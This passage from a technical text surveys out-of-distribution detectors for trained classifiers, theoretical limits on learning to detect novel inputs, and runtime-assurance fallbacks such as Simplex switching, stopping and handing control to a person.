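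### Detectors for trained models

A frozen classifier usually has no later measurement to compare with its answer, so detectors for out-of-distribution inputs (inputs from a different source than the training data) have to score the input itself. The table follows the grouping in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026).

| Family | Basis of the score |
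|---|---|
| Confidence-based | How confident the classifier is in its answer |
| Feature-based | How far the network's internal activations are from those for training inputs |
| Built in during training | For example, an extra "none of these" class |
| External | How well a separate model can reconstruct the input, or how probable it finds the input |

The best-known feature-based score, the Mahalanobis distance, has the same formula as z above, with r now the difference between the input's features and the average features of the nearest training class. A large distance shows that the input is unusual but, unlike a large residual, does not show that a prediction was wrong.

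The reverse error is more dangerous. Suppose the fruit sorter from the previous section measures its confidence by how far a weight is from the 100-gram boundary. It would then classify a five-kilogram melon as an apple with very high confidence. Measuring distance from the training weights would flag the melon, but not a 160-gram cricket ball, because weight alone doesn't distinguish it from an apple.

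Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, found the same failures in image classifiers. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could pick out dogs as unfamiliar. It achieved an AUROC of 53.7 per cent. AUROC is the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores as more unusual than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50 per cent. Training had not required features that separate cats from dogs, so the network's features for the two overlapped.

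Li and colleagues also tried keeping only the features that best distinguished a given set of unfamiliar images from familiar ones. In classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, this raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But keeping the features that worked best for one set made other sets harder to detect, and a designer doesn't know in advance which set the classifier will encounter.

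### When detection can be learned

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked when a method trained only on familiar data can approach the best possible detector as the amount of data grows. They found that it depends on which familiar and unfamiliar distributions the method has to handle.

No detection method works for every pair of training and new distributions. Suppose the sorter has learned about apples and then meets pears of the same weights. Let α be the proportion of pears. Accepting everything gives an error rate of α, and rejecting everything gives 1 − α, so the better choice depends on whether pears make up more than half of the fruit. The training data contain no pears and are the same for every α, so training on more apples wouldn't help the sorter choose.

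Fang and colleagues turn this into a necessary condition. The lowest achievable overall error must equal the weighted sum of the lowest errors achievable on familiar and unfamiliar inputs separately. In the example, each separate error can be zero, but the lowest overall error is the smaller of α and 1 − α.

Detection can fail even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. If all apples weighed an even number of milligrams and all pears an odd number, a rule with only a few thresholds couldn't separate them, because it would have to accept or reject whole ranges of weight. The best choice of ranges would again depend on α. Fang and colleagues prove a general version of this result for classifiers of limited flexibility (finite VC dimension) that can accept infinitely many different inputs.

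Fang and colleagues also prove that detection is learnable in some cases. If there are finitely many possible familiar distributions, detection is learnable exactly when, for each of them, a single available classifier is nearly optimal on both the familiar inputs and every possible unfamiliar distribution. This condition is plausible when unfamiliar images differ clearly from the training images in both content and style. They conclude that designers should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

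*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar impossibility results when success is measured by AUROC, which doesn't depend on α. However, *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several negative results become positive under a looser, "non-uniform" standard of learnability.

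### Shifts the detector was not designed for

Most studies test detectors on new classes of object. *Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023) adds four other kinds of shift: adversarial images, which contain small changes chosen to fool a classifier; computer-generated images; corrupted images, such as blurred ones; and images that contain several known objects. The table gives AUROC in per cent for a vision transformer trained on ImageNet.

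| Detector | New classes | Adversarial | Generated | Corrupted | Several objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 91 | 58 | 65 | 79 | 72 |
| ViM (features and outputs) | 96 | 57 | 61 | 80 | 68 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 89 | 86 | 72 | 96 | 26 |
| Combination of detectors | 95 | 83 | 78 | 93 | 73 |

ViM did very well on new classes but was close to guessing on adversarial images. The Mahalanobis distance did much better on adversarial images but scored images with several objects as more normal than ordinary ones. The combination averaged 84 per cent, compared with 78 for the best single detector. With an older type of network, the figures were 74 and 72, so combining detectors is only a modest improvement.

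The colour of an unfamiliar mark can affect how well a detector finds it. Anthony and colleagues tested 40 detectors on medical and industrial images. In a classifier of skin lesions, the Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5 per cent higher AUROC for red ink marks, which resemble lesions, than for black ones. On the real skin images, when the marks didn't resemble lesions, AUROC fell by an average of 7.1 points for feature-based detectors and 1.5 points for confidence-based ones. The missed marks also reduced the classifier's accuracy, by 9 points for black ink and 20 for purple.

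A separate experiment on chest X-rays supports a causal explanation. Hearts appear bright on these images, and a detector built on a classifier of enlarged hearts found bright squares better than dark ones. When the experimenters darkened the hearts and retrained the classifier, the detector found dark squares better. Anthony and colleagues suggest that colour changes lie along directions in which the network's features vary a lot, and the Mahalanobis distance gives those directions little weight.

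*Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) finds that the best detector depends on the subject matter of the familiar images. *ODP-Bench* (2025) uses 1,444 trained models and 29 test sets to evaluate methods that predict a model's accuracy after a shift. The methods work for some shifts, such as artificial corruptions, but not for all the complex shifts found in practice.

Detectors also give little information about what has changed. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), standard scores separated familiar from unfamiliar images well, but the scores for different kinds of unfamiliar image overlapped heavily. One alarm score is therefore often not enough to choose a response, since a blurred photograph may mean the lens needs cleaning, while a new class of object may require a person's help.

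Even when a detector has a high AUROC, most of its alarms can be false if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 90 per cent of unfamiliar inputs and 5 per cent of familiar ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, it flags 90 unfamiliar and 4,995 familiar ones, so fewer than 2 per cent of its alarms are real. If the whole stream of inputs becomes unfamiliar at once, evidence accumulates from one input to the next, as in the cumulative-sum test. If flags are independent, the probability that three consecutive inputs are all flagged is 73 per cent after the shift, compared with one in 8,000 for familiar inputs.

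### Switching to a simpler controller

An alarm is useful only if the system has a better action to switch to. In the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) credits to Sha (2001), a complex controller normally runs the plant and a simpler, verified one takes over when necessary. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), a decision module switches to the simpler controller if the complex one's actions could become unsafe, and switches back once the plant is safe and stable.

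The decision module has to check whether the fallback could still bring the plant to safety from its present state. This avoids the limits on learning to detect unfamiliar data, because the module doesn't have to recognise novel inputs. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this arrangement because engineers can't yet fully verify realistic systems with learned parts. But the arrangement requires a description of danger in measurable quantities, such as a drone's distance from an obstacle. There is no such description for a classifier of skin lesions.

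The main assumption is that the fallback can reach a safe state in time. Consider the unstable plant from earlier, x' = x + u + d, with u between −1 and 1. Suppose the main controller fails at x = 0.2 and outputs zero. Without a disturbance, the fallback can still recover the plant until x reaches 1, which takes 1.6 seconds. With a persistent disturbance of 0.5, the limit falls to x = 0.5, and the plant reaches it in 0.36 seconds. A detector that uses ten readings, taken at ten per second, takes one second to respond, which is fast enough in the first case but too slow in the second.

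The safe region therefore depends on the disturbance, which may be unmodelled. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes the trade-off in choosing when to calculate the region. Calculating it during operation accounts for current conditions but may need too much computing power, while a region fixed in advance must be small enough for the worst expected conditions, which causes unnecessary switches. The paper combines the two approaches by measuring in advance how each fallback recovers, then using those measurements to build the region during operation. In its tests, the sideways deviation stayed below the 1-metre limit, with one brief intervention per run on average.

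Verifying the fallback also requires a model of the plant and bounds on the disturbances. If the real disturbance exceeds those bounds, the proof no longer applies. A second controller does not help if it relies on the same faulty sensor. *GURU* notes that in nuclear plants, the main concern with digital controls is a software fault shared by every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs.

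Hidden states cause a further problem, because an action can look safe from the measurements but be dangerous in the plant's true state. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) examines whether engineers can certify the checking module once and then replace the learned controller freely, and argues that a widely used certification method violates the conditions this requires.

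Switching to the fallback controller can itself disturb the plant. Suppose the main controller was cancelling a constant disturbance of 1 in the original example plant, and the fallback is the integral controller u = −x − z. If z starts at 0, the fallback has to build up the correction again, and the error rises to 0.37 before it dies away. Starting z at 1, the correction already in use, avoids this.

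### Slowing down, stopping and asking a person

Slowing down gives a system more time to respond. A car travelling at 30 metres per second that takes one second to detect a problem and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 105 metres to stop. At half the speed it needs 34 metres. Slowing down helps only if a slower system is safer, which is false for an aeroplane close to its stalling speed and doubtful for a car in fast traffic.

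Stopping is safe only if the plant is safe at rest. A robot arm in an empty cell usually is, but a drone that stops its motors falls, and a car that stops on a railway crossing is in more danger than before. Some systems have to keep working to reach a safe state, such as a drone that needs enough battery to fly home. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore checks both whether the next manoeuvre is safe and whether a command leaves enough budget to complete the mission.

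Asking a person for help assumes that someone is available, can understand the situation quickly and knows more than the system does. A radiologist can look at a flagged X-ray the next morning if the case isn't urgent. If a driver needs ten seconds to take over, a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 300 metres in that time, and it has to drive that distance safely with a model that may no longer fit.
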